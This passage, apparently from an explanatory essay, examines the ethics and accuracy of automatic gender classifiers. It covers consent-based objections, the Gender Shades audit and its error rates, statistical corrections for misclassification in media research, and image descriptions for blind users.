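Dong and Wang call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which for them includes having other people recognise it. By this definition, every prediction is illegitimate to some degree, because even making a correct one means assuming that an outsider can work out a person's gender, which disregards the person's authority over it. Keyes argues that a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms".

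The previous section treated first-person authority as a claim about what gender is, and that claim is contested. Logue writes in *Gender Fictionalism* that philosophers who study the nature of gender generally see no hope for the view that being a woman is a matter of identifying as one. Logue adds that only this kind of view accommodates the strongest form of first-person authority, and sets out to secure that authority.

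In the philosophy master's thesis *Automated Misgendering*, Hoefsloot (2021) avoids the dispute by making the claim purely moral. On this view, people who disagree with what someone says about their gender must still respect that person's authority on the matter. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a patient is wrong to refuse an operation still may not operate.

Kukla and Lance make another argument in *Telling Gender*. They see calling someone a man or a woman as less like describing them than like pronouncing a couple married, an act that gives people a place in society and that only some people have the standing to perform. On this view, a stranger can wrong you by announcing your gender, even correctly. One critic has replied that most of the labels people give each other ignore what the labelled person would say. If those labels all fail as pronouncements, it is hard to see how they could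 shape anyone's place in society. The account also fits a camera that alerts a guard much better than it fits the shop's counting system, which announces nothing about anyone.

### People guess too

Anyone who calls a stranger "sir" has also classified a face by gender without asking. If a shop wrongs its visitors by using a camera to do this, a waiter who calls his customers "sir" seems to wrong them too.

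People also guess each other's gender without asking, but Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that a person who guesses wrong can apologise and remember when corrected, while current classifiers give the people they label no way to change the result. Dong and Wang add that people revise their ideas of what men and women look like through such encounters. Software keeps the dividing line between men and women it learned in training until its developer updates it.

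The women's app Giggle shows the limits of this answer. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, the app's classifier accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, as a woman. Some months later a human reviewer, by many accounts the company's chief executive, decided from her picture that she was a man and blocked her. Here the reviewer made the mistake and would not undo it. Correcting a label depends on the organisation listening to complaints, which an organisation that uses software could also do.

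A stronger objection to automatic gender recognition is its scale. It has always been easy to guess one stranger's gender, but software can now do so for every face in an archive and combine the results with other facts about the same people, with little effort. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of more than 50 AI models that read images, concludes that such models have turned violations of individuals' privacy from "high-effort human inference into low-cost automated capabilities". It attributes the risk mainly to the models' ability to link clues about a person across several pictures. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) includes gender among the traits that software may infer from everyday personal videos.

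How long a label lasts matters for similar reasons. A waiter forgets his guess about a customer's gender by evening, but a company can keep a label for years and sell it. These objections apply strongly to searchable collections of labelled pictures, but barely to a shop that deletes its data.

A different reply is that some trans people find it affirming when a classifier reads them correctly. Dong and Wang cite research on trans people who run their own photographs through classifiers to see whether they pass, meaning whether others would take them for the gender they are. Dong and Wang object that these users have to fit a boundary that someone else set, and two of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees expected trans people to hold themselves to the software's standards. Even so, an adult can reasonably choose to do this. It is a good counterexample to the view that no use is acceptable,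 but it doesn't justify cameras that people have not chosen.

### Asking first

Asking people for consent would usually make the classifier unnecessary, because a company that can ask for consent can also ask for their gender. One of the technologists in the interviews said that technology should "just ask" people for their pronouns. Hamidi and colleagues recommend that systems tell users whether and how they will assign a gender, let them decline, and let them describe their gender in their own words.

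Quaresmini and Zanotti try to combine automatic classification with asking people their gender. Their design shows the user the predicted label and invites a correction to "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The user's answer always overrides the prediction, but if the user types nothing for five seconds, the program confirms the prediction.

Quaresmini and Zanotti consider the objection that the program could simply ask users their gender. They accept that their design is slower and less automatic, but argue that fairness matters more than efficiency. This justifies letting users correct the program's guess, but doesn't explain why the program should guess first. Because they trained it on pictures labelled only male or female, its first guess is wrong for every non-binary user, who must then correct it. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that placing this burden on marginalised people may itself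 be unjust. The design also works only where there is a user at a screen, as in a phone app, so it does nothing for people who walk past a camera.

Their other proposal goes further and would allow gender classifiers only where the label does not decide whether someone gets a service or an advantage. This rules out the check at Giggle and a ticket machine that gives women a discount. It allows an online clothes shop to guess which section to open, as long as the customer can correct the guess before the shop acts on it. The rule also removes the incentive to lie, since a man gains nothing by telling the program he is a woman. It would need an addition to cover surveillance, because a system can track and expose people without refusing them anything.

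### A classifier that is never wrong

Hoefsloot asks whether it would be ethical to use gender classifiers "in their most accurate and fair form". A perfect classifier's label would always match what the person would say if asked, whatever their skin colour or age, and whether or not they are trans or non-binary. The scientific objection gives good reasons to think no face classifier could do this, but imagining one that could shows which ethical objections are about errors.

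Without wrong labels, a toilet alarm would never stop a trans woman at the women's door. A non-binary person would still have no toilet to use, but that problem comes from the building, which has only men's and women's toilets.

Some of the harm from correct labels gets worse as classifiers become more accurate. Take again the trans woman who still wears a man's suit to work, and suppose she has told nobody there that she is trans. An ordinary classifier would probably misgender her, and her secret would be safe. A perfect one would reveal it to her employer. A hostile government could run a perfect classifier over the nation's identity photographs, compare the labels with birth records, and list every trans citizen whose gender does not match the record. Critics who fear exposure therefore have reason to dread the gains in accuracy that critics concerned only with errors should welcome.

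The objection about consent is unaffected, and people who rely on it reject the technology outright. Hoefsloot judges the use of even the best classifier immoral because it disrespects people's authority over their gender. Keyes sees no way to make inferring gender from the outside compatible with trans lives, and tells designers to avoid the technology altogether. But Hamidi and colleagues, whose participants were very negative, write in an essay reprinted by Scientific American that they do not necessarily want developers to abandon these algorithms.

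Dong and Wang take a position in between, using the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Any restriction of a right infringes it and needs a justification, but only an unjustified restriction violates it. They think that labelling someone's gender always needs a justification and occasionally has one. For a study of discrimination, the benefit must be one that researchers could not get otherwise, and there must be no reasonable alternative, such as records in which people stated their own gender. Hoefsloot also makes a practical concession. Because abolition seems unrealistic, the thesis proposes that users treat a classifier's result as "probabilistic information" and always defer to what the person says.

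The objection to all gender classification without asking holds only if a guess can wrong someone even when it is correct, nobody acts on it and it soon disappears. Anyone who thinks a shop's camera can wrong customers in this way has to explain why a waiter's silent guess is different. The difference can't be permanence or consequences, because the camera's guess has neither. It could be scale, but a thousand harmless guesses do not obviously add up to a wrong. The objection to particular uses avoids this difficulty and is enough to rule out toilet alarms, checks at the entrance to a service, and any system that stores gender labels alongside people's names.

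## The case for auditing and the Gender Shades study

Critics can tell designers not to build gender classifiers, but by 2017 Microsoft, IBM and Face++ were already selling them. Some researchers therefore set out to audit these products, which meant testing them from outside the companies and publishing how often they were wrong, and about whom.

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, became the best-known auditor of these systems after software failed on her own face. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that she was working on an art installation that followed people's head movements, but it was so unreliable for darker-skinned users that her team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate it. She recounts on the project's question-and-answer page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, that she later ran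 her profile picture through four face-analysis demonstrations. Two found no face, and the other two misgendered her.

### The argument for auditing

The auditors start from the fact that the systems are already in use and hard to avoid. Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, that a neighbour's doorbell camera or a bystander's upload can capture even people who try to opt out. Deciding not to build new classifiers does not help people whom existing ones already label.

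Customers also could not find out how well existing gender classifiers worked. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) read the documentation of the Microsoft, IBM and Face++ services. (Gebru was a computer scientist at Microsoft Research.) None of the companies reported how its gender classifier scored on any existing benchmark (a fixed set of labelled test images) or described its training data. Microsoft conceded only that its results "may not always be 100% precise", and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

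A single accuracy figure can be high even when one group gets most of the errors. The benchmarks of the time made this worse. In Adience, a common test set for gender classifiers, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin and only 7.4% were darker-skinned women, so a company could report a high score even if its classifier did badly on darker-skinned women.

Published gaps in accuracy between groups give outsiders grounds to act. Buolamwini demands that police not use any face-analysis system unless its accuracy by group has been publicly audited, and that citizens decide whether their town uses such systems at all. She also asks whether companies would have tolerated the same failure rate "in a different subgroup".

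Someone who wants gender classifiers abolished can accept the case for auditing, since a high error rate is as good a reason to withdraw a product as to improve it. The weakest part of the case is the claim that audits lead to action, because publishing an error rate does not oblige anyone to act, and companies may respond by improving only that figure. An accuracy audit also does not address the objection about consent. Buolamwini and Gebru write that accountability should include ways for people to consent and to seek redress, but they did not study either.

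*Gender Shades*, the master's thesis that led to the paper (Buolamwini, 2017), gives the low cost of testing as one reason for choosing gender. It also contrasts "verifiable traits like gender" with predictions such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, which nobody can check for years. An auditor can check a gender label against what people already know about the person in the photograph. This takes only one photograph per person, while a test of face recognition needs at least two.

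Keyes would dispute the word "verifiable", because an observer cannot verify what only the person knows. The argument that gender is easy to check still holds if the thing checked is perceived gender, and the thesis comes close to that position. It describes classifiers that learn from photographs as inferring how people in a culture display gender, rather than estimating biological sex.

### How Buolamwini and Gebru built the test

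Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in six countries: South Africa (437), Senegal (149), Rwanda (75), Sweden (349), Finland (197) and Iceland (63). They chose parliamentarians because their identities are public and governments post their portraits under permissive licences. They chose countries with high shares of women in parliament, and combined African and Nordic ones to get a wide range of skin colour. Women made up 44.6% of the set.

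Gender Shades classified skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, six types from light to dark that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. It used skin type instead of race because people of one race can differ widely in skin colour and racial categories vary between countries. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin types. Types I to III counted as "lighter" (53.6% of the set) and types IV to VI as "darker" (46.4%). An estimate from a photograph can easily be one type off, and using two broad groups reduces the effect of such errors. The scale is coarse at the dark end, since three of its six types cover people whom others see as white.

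Annotators labeled each politician's gender from their name, any gendered title, prefixes such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph, without asking the politicians. "Female" and "male" in this benchmark therefore mean that the annotators perceived the person as a woman or a man. Buolamwini and Gebru used two labels because the companies and the older benchmarks did, and they call this a "reductionist view of gender" that does not address transgender identities. They also note that the companies never explained whether their software was supposed to detect gender identity or biological sex.

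Because of these labels, the test cannot give an error rate for trans people. It would score a trans politician according to the name and title they used in public, and it has no correct answer for a non-binary one. But the annotators knew more than a stranger who sees only a face, and if a classifier labels a member of parliament who goes by Ms as "male", it has misgendered her on nearly any account of gender.

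### Whom the software got wrong

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru evaluated the three commercial services. They broke the results down by gender and skin type together, which they call an intersectional analysis, after the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for how race and gender combine in discrimination. The share of people in each group whom the software labelled wrongly was:

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
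| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, and each misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Breaking down the results by skin type or gender alone would have hidden part of this disparity. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people overall, but it was nearly perfect on darker-skinned men.

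Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the set but accounted for about 61% of IBM's mistakes. IBM mislabelled 34.7% of these roughly 271 women, or about 94, and its overall error rate of 12.1% corresponds to about 154 mistakes. Lighter-skinned men were 30.3% of the set, and IBM mislabelled only one of them.

If each group's error rate had stayed the same, overall error would have been much lower with the mix of people in Adience, an older benchmark: 7.4% darker-skinned women, 6.4% darker-skinned men, 44.6% lighter-skinned women and 41.6% lighter-skinned men. IBM's overall error would have been about 6.6% instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's about 2.7% instead of 6.3%. Real scores would differ because Adience's pictures are less uniform than official portraits, but the calculation shows that changing the mix of people can roughly halve an error rate without changing the software.

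MIT News reported that two of the services had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for women with the darkest skin, type VI. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The project's own page also compares results with a coin toss, but it mistakenly describes some as "only a little over 30 percent correct". The error rate was a little over 30%, and IBM's service classified 65.3% of darker-skinned women correctly.

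Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. If the 271 women are treated as a random sample, the usual margin of error on IBM's 34.7% is about six percentage points either way. They were not a random sample, though. Members of parliament are mostly well past thirty, and Buolamwini's thesis reports that in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifiers mislabelled women more often the further past thirty they were. The software might therefore do better on younger women. But Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary snapshots, because official portraits have steady lighting and subjects facing the camera.

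IBM was the only one of the three companies to return confidence scores, and these were unequal too. They were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A customer who discarded low-scoring labels would remove some of the wrong ones but would also leave more darker-skinned women without a label.

### Whether the photographs explain the gap

Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set came from African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. The software might simply have struggled with worse photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits alone, because they matched the European ones in resolution, had the most consistent pose and lighting, and showed both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The error rates were:

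| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 36.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 33.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The gap is as large as before, so image quality is not the main cause. The zero error rates for lighter-skinned women are weak evidence of accuracy, because the South African set included only about 27 of them. A service that mislabelled one such woman in ten would still have a roughly 6% chance of getting all 27 right. The comparison with the darker-skinned men is more convincing, because there were about 192 of them. They sat for the same kind of portrait, and Microsoft labelled every one of them correctly while getting nearly a quarter of the darker-skinned women wrong.

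That comparison also suggests that skin colour does not explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru propose that darker skin may be associated with face shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rare in the companies' training data. For example, the thesis describes a program that has learned to associate short hair with men and is then used on a population where women usually have short hair. Later experiments by Muthukumar and colleagues also cast doubt on skin colour as the explanation, but they suggest that hair does not explain the gap either.

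A similar pattern appears beyond the three companies' systems and photographs of politicians. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) trained five freely available neural networks on FairFace, a collection of web photographs covering seven racial groups, and tested them on 10,954 other pictures from it. Most of the networks were about 91% accurate overall, but all five were least accurate on Black women, averaging 74.9%. Two of the networks did better on women than on men in every racial group except the Black one. Middle Eastern men, not white men, had the highest accuracy. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that differences in bone structure are the cause, but their test did not establish this.

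### What the published metrics mean

Buolamwini and Gebru calculate each error rate as 1 minus the "positive predictive value" (PPV). PPV usually means the share of faces labelled female that are women. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of women whom the software labels female. If a program labels ten faces female and nine of them are women, its PPV is 90%. If the pictures contain twenty women in total, its recall is 45%.

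The figures printed as PPV are consistent with recall, the share of each group's members whom the software labelled correctly. Since everybody in the set belongs to one of the two gender groups, the average of the groups' recall, weighted by group size, must equal the overall accuracy. For Face++, the printed PPV is 78.7% for women, who were 44.6% of the set, and 99.3% for men, who were 55.4%. The weighted average is 0.446 × 78.7% + 0.554 × 99.3% = 90.1%, and the reported overall accuracy is 90.0%. The printed TPR figures of 98.9% for women and 85.1% for men would give 91.3%.

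The set had 566 women and 704 men. If Face++ recognised 78.7% of the women and 99.3% of the men, it labelled 445 women and 5 men female, and 699 men and 121 women male. Women therefore made up 98.9% of the 450 faces labelled female, and men made up 85.2% of the 820 labelled male. These percentages match the figures that the paper prints as TPR, apart from a rounding difference of 0.1 points.

The two names therefore seem to be swapped. Buolamwini and Gebru's commentary fits this reading, because they say a high TPR for women means that a prediction of female is likely to be correct, which is the definition of PPV. The thesis also counts errors per group, listing the share of women each classifier labelled male.

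The mix-up does not undermine the main result, because the 34.7% is the share of darker-skinned women whom IBM's software called men, which is how nearly everyone has read it. If the printed name were right, 34.7% of the darker-skinned faces the software labelled female would have belonged to men. The printed "false positive rates", however, need a different reading. The 14.9% given for women on Face++ is the share of faces the software labelled male that belonged to women (121 of 820).

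### From gender labels to other kinds of face analysis

Many people took Gender Shades to be about face recognition. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), the media generally failed to distinguish gender classification from face recognition, and one headline read "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". ITIF made the same complaint about coverage of a follow-up audit of Amazon. NIST also wrote, in a 2019 report quoted in the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, that the studies behind the claims "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms".

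Amazon dismissed the follow-up audit on the ground that face analysis is not face recognition. A group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, replied that bias in one system is "cause for concern in the other", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). The concern is reasonable because both kinds of program learn from a large set of photographs, and if the set contains few darker-skinned women, both may do badly on them. Buolamwini told MIT News that the method was what mattered, because the same data-driven techniques are used to unlock phones and look for suspects.

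NIST's own tests bore out the concern in 2019, when it found that most face recognition algorithms matched photographs less accurately for some demographic groups than for others. The size of the difference depended on the algorithm. NIST's report credited the two MIT audits as a "cautionary tale", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*. The audits had pointed to a possible problem with face matching, but they could not show which matching products had it or how badly. To measure that, NIST needed millions of mugshots, visa photographs and other government portraits.

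Error rates for gender classification do not apply to face recognition, because a program can fail at one task and succeed at the other. A face recognition program may correctly match a woman to her passport photograph even if a gender classifier labels her "male", and a program that labels every woman correctly may confuse two women with each other.

A gender test also does not measure the failure that first caught Buolamwini's attention, which was that software did not find her face. The thesis calculates its error rates only from the faces that each service detected. It reports an error rate of 28.21% for Rwandan women on Face++, which is possible only with 11 mistakes in 39 faces, but the set contained 45 Rwandan women. Face++ seems to have missed the other six, which do not count as errors. An auditor who wants to measure face detection has to report the missed faces separately.

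Error rates do not measure every harm. In her testimony Buolamwini uses "exclusion overhead" to mean the extra time and effort people spend trying to fit into a system designed for others. Her example is a trans former Uber driver who had to pass more than 100 identity checks in 18 months. Each check would have taken up working time even if the software had eventually accepted every selfie.

### Why Keyes wants an audit too

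The auditors and the abolitionists cite each other's work. In her testimony, Buolamwini refers the committee to Keyes for the harms of binary gender classification. In her thesis, she warns that software that tries to classify trans people could out them, and says that assessing how people use face classification is "just as important as evaluating the accuracy of classifications". Keyes cites Gender Shades to argue that gender-controlled toilets would be most dangerous for trans women of colour.

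Keyes tells designers to avoid gender classifiers entirely, but also suggests, as future work, a "full algorithmic audit" that would test the best-performing models on pictures of trans people. Keyes says the audit should include people of different races, because existing results showed lower accuracy for darker-skinned women and because trans women of colour suffer a disproportionate share of violence.

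These positions are consistent, because Keyes wants the audit for a different purpose. Buolamwini and Gebru define accountability partly as working to close the gaps that a test reveals, so they would see equal error rates in a later test as progress. Keyes wants to know how inaccurate the technology is in practice and how much harm it might therefore do. Keyes would still object to a perfectly accurate system because of the problem of consent, but poor results would give opponents of a particular toilet alarm or entry check evidence to show the people planning to install it.

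The audit Keyes describes would be harder to run than Gender Shades. Names and titles could not supply the correct labels, because some trans people have not been able to change them, so the labels would have to come from the people in the pictures. Privacy would also be a bigger problem. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the parliamentary portraits because European data-protection law now covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It offers the services' original responses instead. A collection of trans people's faces labelled with their genders would be much more sensitive than official portraits of politicians, since a hostile government could use it as a list of trans people. The Instagram test by Scheuerman and colleagues, which included trans people's pictures, appeared a year after Keyes's request.

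## The case for keeping gender classifiers in use

Many people who know the error rates in Gender Shades would still keep gender classifiers. Some say the software works as it should because it detects sex, not gender. Researchers who study bias make a narrower case. They need to count the women in millions of pictures, which is too many to label by hand. Others say blind people may want software to tell them who is in a photograph.

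### The claim that the software detects sex

*Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*, an article in The College Fix, an American news site about universities, defends gender classifiers in its account of the Instagram test by Scheuerman and colleagues. According to the article, the services recognised people by the "immutable characteristics that make them male or female". On this view, the software is not at fault for its poor results on trans and non-binary people, because identity is an inner condition that a camera cannot necessarily detect.

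The results of the Instagram test do not fit the claim that the software detects sex. Software that detected sex assigned at birth would have labelled nearly all the trans men female, but on average the services labelled about 70% of them male. The article also reports that half the systems labelled Scheuerman, who has long hair, a woman. A defender could more plausibly reply that the software detects the body as it is now, including a beard grown after testosterone treatment. But a beard is not immutable, and such features are hard to separate from perceived gender in a photograph.

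The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also says that these systems measure "physical features, not mental content", but it takes no position on gender identity. It uses the point to warn that in a state that restricts toilets by sex assigned at birth, the police might treat a classifier's alert as grounds for an arrest. Greater accuracy would make this worse, because a program that detected sex at birth without error would flag every trans woman who used the women's toilets.

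A more defensible claim is that gender classifiers predict perceived gender, do so well for most people, and should be judged use by use. Dong and Wang defend these predictions only for describing groups or auditing institutions, a use they call imputation. Even a perfectly accurate classifier is unacceptable to them if the question is trivial, and proof of a disparity may bring no real benefit if nobody acts on it.

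### Counting women in films and generated pictures

The oldest use of this kind is in studying films. In *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies*, Mazières, Menezes and Roth (2020) took one frame every two seconds from 3,776 films released between 1985 and 2019, and their software found nearly 10 million faces. Women accounted for 34.5% of the faces in the average film, and their share rose over the period to near parity. With that many faces, it is hard to dispute the paper's argument that such questions would be "hardly tractable with only a human workforce".

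The Geena Davis Institute, which campaigns for better representation in the media, used Google's software to study 12 years of scripted US television. The software inferred what the institute calls "perceived gender expression", and the study found that male characters had about 16 percentage points more screen time than female ones. Google's *Using AI to study demographic representation in Indian TV* describes a similar study of ten popular shows in five Indian languages.

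More recent studies use general-purpose image models. *On-Screen Inertia* (2026), a study of Hollywood from 1900 to 2024, used GPT-4 to label the people on film posters by gender, posture and style of portrayal, and reports 99.5% accuracy for gender. *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (Taka, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows audiences the perceived gender and age of the faces in a film. It labelled 68% of the faces in *Mamma Mia!* female, and 27% of those in *Black Panther*. The 30 people who tried it found it useful overall, but their trust in the gender and age labels was moderate to low. Only 19 understood that the percentages described appearances on screen, and seven thought they described the cast.

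Image generators raise the same question on a larger scale. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gave five generators 3,217 requests that mentioned no gender, such as a person doing an everyday activity, and kept about 2.3 million pictures. Women appeared in about 88% of the pictures of baby care and 3% of the pictures of lawn mowing. Small changes in wording can also change the proportion of women. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) got women 22.6% of the time when they asked Stable Diffusion for a photo with the face of "one person", and 54.8% of the time when they asked for "a person".

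Meister and colleagues note that image search engines can also return stereotyped results. To measure how often this happens, a researcher has to decide who in the results looks like a woman.

Researchers' reasons for labelling gender vary in quality. *A Large Scale Analysis* gives the good reason that with generated pictures "there is no risk of misidentifying a real person". *On-Screen Inertia* also infers gender from names, and defends its two categories as "consistent with the output of Genderize", the program it used to infer them. This explains where the categories came from but doesn't justify them. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, acknowledge that gender is a spectrum but use two categories "for the sake of simplicity" and because the programs they tested offered no others.

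### When perceived gender is the right quantity

Dong and Wang ask readers to imagine a woman or non-binary researcher who walks into a computer science conference and sees a room full of people who appear to be men. The researcher may feel out of place without knowing how anyone there identifies, and few people would call that impression baseless. The impression is based on how the people in the room look, so perceived gender is the right thing to measure.

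The same holds for street harassment, since a catcaller treats a non-binary person whom he takes for a woman as he treats women. A survey that sorted victims by identity alone would miss part of the pattern. The right quantity depends on how the inequality comes about, and the examples below follow Dong and Wang's account:

| Question | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| How do films and adverts depict women? | Perceived gender |
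| Do recruiters who look at candidates' photos online favour men? | Perceived gender |
| How much less do women earn than men? | Gender identity, from people's own answers |
| Do employers discriminate against trans people? | Gender identity, from people's own answers |
| Does medical care differ with people's bodies? | Sex characteristics |

Running a classifier over photographs of employees is the wrong way to estimate a pay gap, because the classifier infers gender from appearance and can get it wrong. Conversely, a study of recruiters who see only photographs could misjudge their bias if it relied on candidates' stated gender, even if every candidate gave it with full consent, because the recruiters were reacting to the gender they perceived.

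Dong and Wang use a distinction from the writer Julia Serano to explain the limit of the method. Traditional sexism treats women and femininity as inferior, and oppositional sexism punishes people who depart from what others expect of their gender. Counts of perceived gender can reveal traditional sexism, but they are mostly useless for detecting oppositional sexism, because a two-label classifier gives every trans or non-binary person one of its two labels and the totals don't show who is trans or non-binary.

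Dong and Wang also warn against rejecting all such measurements as invalid. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau looked for racial disparities in car loans. It had no record of borrowers' race, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses. Companies and politicians who wanted to weaken the bureau attacked the method as bad statistics. A blanket rule against inferred categories would have helped them. Some inferred categories may still be unsound, and many studies leave out the arithmetic needed to judge how far to trust a count.

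### How wrong labels distort a count

Suppose a set of pictures shows only men and women, and p is the true share of women. The software labels some of the women female, and it also labels some of the men female. The share of women that it reports is therefore:

measured share = p × (share of women labelled correctly) + (1 − p) × (share of men labelled wrongly)

In the Gender Shades test, IBM's service correctly labelled 65.3% of darker-skinned women as women and mislabelled 12.0% of darker-skinned men as women. In a set of darker-skinned faces split evenly between women and men, it would label about 38.7% of the faces as women (0.5 × 65.3% + 0.5 × 12.0%). A researcher who relied on that figure would wrongly conclude that women were under-represented.

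The service can also overstate the share of women. If women were only 10% of the set, it would report 17.3%, because it would mistake more men for women than women for men. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when women are about 26% of the set. The service would also understate changes in the share. If the true share rose from 30% to 50%, the reported share would rise by less than 11 points.

Classification errors distort comparisons between groups most. IBM's service labelled 92.9% of lighter-skinned women correctly and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men wrongly, so it would report that women made up 46.6% of a balanced set of lighter-skinned faces. A study comparing two film industries, one with mostly darker-skinned casts and one with mostly lighter-skinned casts, could find an eight-point gap in women's share of faces even if women appeared equally often in both.

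Anyone who knows both rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation for p:

p = (measured share − share of men labelled wrongly) ÷ (share of women labelled correctly − share of men labelled wrongly)

For the balanced darker-skinned set, this gives (38.65 − 12.0) ÷ (65.3 − 12.0) = 50%. Statisticians call this method the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper.

Teo and colleagues tested a version of this correction on faces from the image generator StyleGAN2. Hand labelling showed that 64.2% of the faces were female. The estimate from a classifier with about 97% accuracy was 61.0%, and the correction raised it to 63.8%. Some earlier papers had claimed to make generators fairer by less than the measurement error that Teo and colleagues found, so those improvements may not have been real.

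### When nobody knows the error rates

The correction needs the software's error rates for women and for men, which a researcher seldom has. Suppose a researcher knows only that the software labels at least 65.3% of women correctly and at most 12.0% of men wrongly. If it labels 38.7% of people as women, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to about 59%, so the researcher could not tell whether women were a minority.

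Correcting a figure with rates borrowed from another test can make it less accurate. Applying the rates for darker-skinned faces to the balanced set of lighter-skinned faces would adjust the figure from 46.6% to 64.9%. One program's rates can't be used for another program either. Lyu and colleagues ran seven detection methods on the same 6,000 generated images, which two annotators had labelled by hand. All seven classified more than 96% of the men correctly, but their accuracy for women ranged from 37% to 94%.

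The error rates also have to stay the same throughout the set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a different kind of classifier, lists this among its assumptions. The assumption fails for films from different decades, because lighting, make-up and picture quality change over time. Mazières and colleagues found that their software overcounted women more in older films than in recent ones. Without correction, that error would have hidden part of the rise in women's share.

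To correct for the classifier's errors, they took 1,000 frames with one detected face each, half labelled female and half male, and asked colleagues to judge the gender of each face. The "female" labels were right 65% of the time and the "male" labels 84.5%. They then counted each "female" label as 0.65 of a woman and 0.35 of a man, and weighted the "male" labels in the same way, using separate rates for each period.

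Correcting the labels with overall error rates is sensible for a large collection but poor for a single film, because how often a "female" label is right depends on the proportion of women in the film. In a film with no men, every "female" label is correct, yet the method would still count 35% of those women as men. It also could not estimate any film's share of women as above 65% or below 15.5%, so the differences between films look smaller than they are.

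Correcting for a weak classifier's known error rates magnifies the uncertainty in its results. With IBM's rates for darker-skinned faces, the correction divides by 0.533, so an uncertainty of 3 points in the reported share becomes almost 6. If the classifier is bad enough, the range of plausible answers can be too wide to be useful, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) warns about classifiers in drug discovery.

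The formula does not account for discarded pictures or for the limits of the hand-labelled sample. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, CLIP-Prob, a method that discards pictures when it is unsure of the gender, correctly classified 98.2% of the pictures it kept. But it discarded 81% of the usable pictures and overstated one generator's gender bias by 27%. The hand-labelled sample records only what the annotators perceived, so it can correct a count of people who look like women to those annotators, but not a count of women. The formula also leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

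Researchers can reduce some of the error by adding up the software's scores instead of counting its labels, so that a face scored 0.6 for "female" counts as 0.6 of a woman. According to Dong and Wang, totals computed this way have come closer to people's own answers about their gender. The method works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 60% of the faces scored 0.6 are women, and researchers need a labelled sample to check that too.

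### Describing pictures for blind people

Dong and Wang mention usefulness to blind people as a possible benefit of gender prediction but do not evaluate it. They cite a 2021 paper by Bennett and colleagues on how image descriptions handle race, gender and disability. The argument is that blind people should have equal access to what a picture shows. A sighted person who looks at a wedding photograph immediately forms an impression of everyone's gender. A blind person who hears "two people cutting a cake" gets less information, and may reasonably ask why software should leave out what everyone else can see.

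The user has also chosen the tool, and it need not store anything, so the worries about tracking and scale that apply to cameras in shops mostly do not apply here. Using the tool this way is much like a sighted person guessing privately.

The statistical methods that compensate for classifier errors in research do not help when software describes a photograph to a blind user. Each description is about one person, so errors cannot average out, and no formula can correct a single label. The user may also have no way to check the label. If the software calls a trans woman in a friend's photograph a man, the user may repeat the mistake in a comment to her.

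A good description can avoid most of this. It can first use whatever the caption or post says about the person. Simple image classifiers ignore this information, as Dong and Wang point out. Otherwise it can report what is visible, such as a short grey beard and a dark suit, and let the user draw the same conclusion a sighted person would. Many blind users may find that tiresome and prefer to hear "a man", and since the information is for them, their preference should count for a lot. Even then, "appears to be a man" is more accurate and only two or three words longer.

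### Whether the studies spread the binary they use

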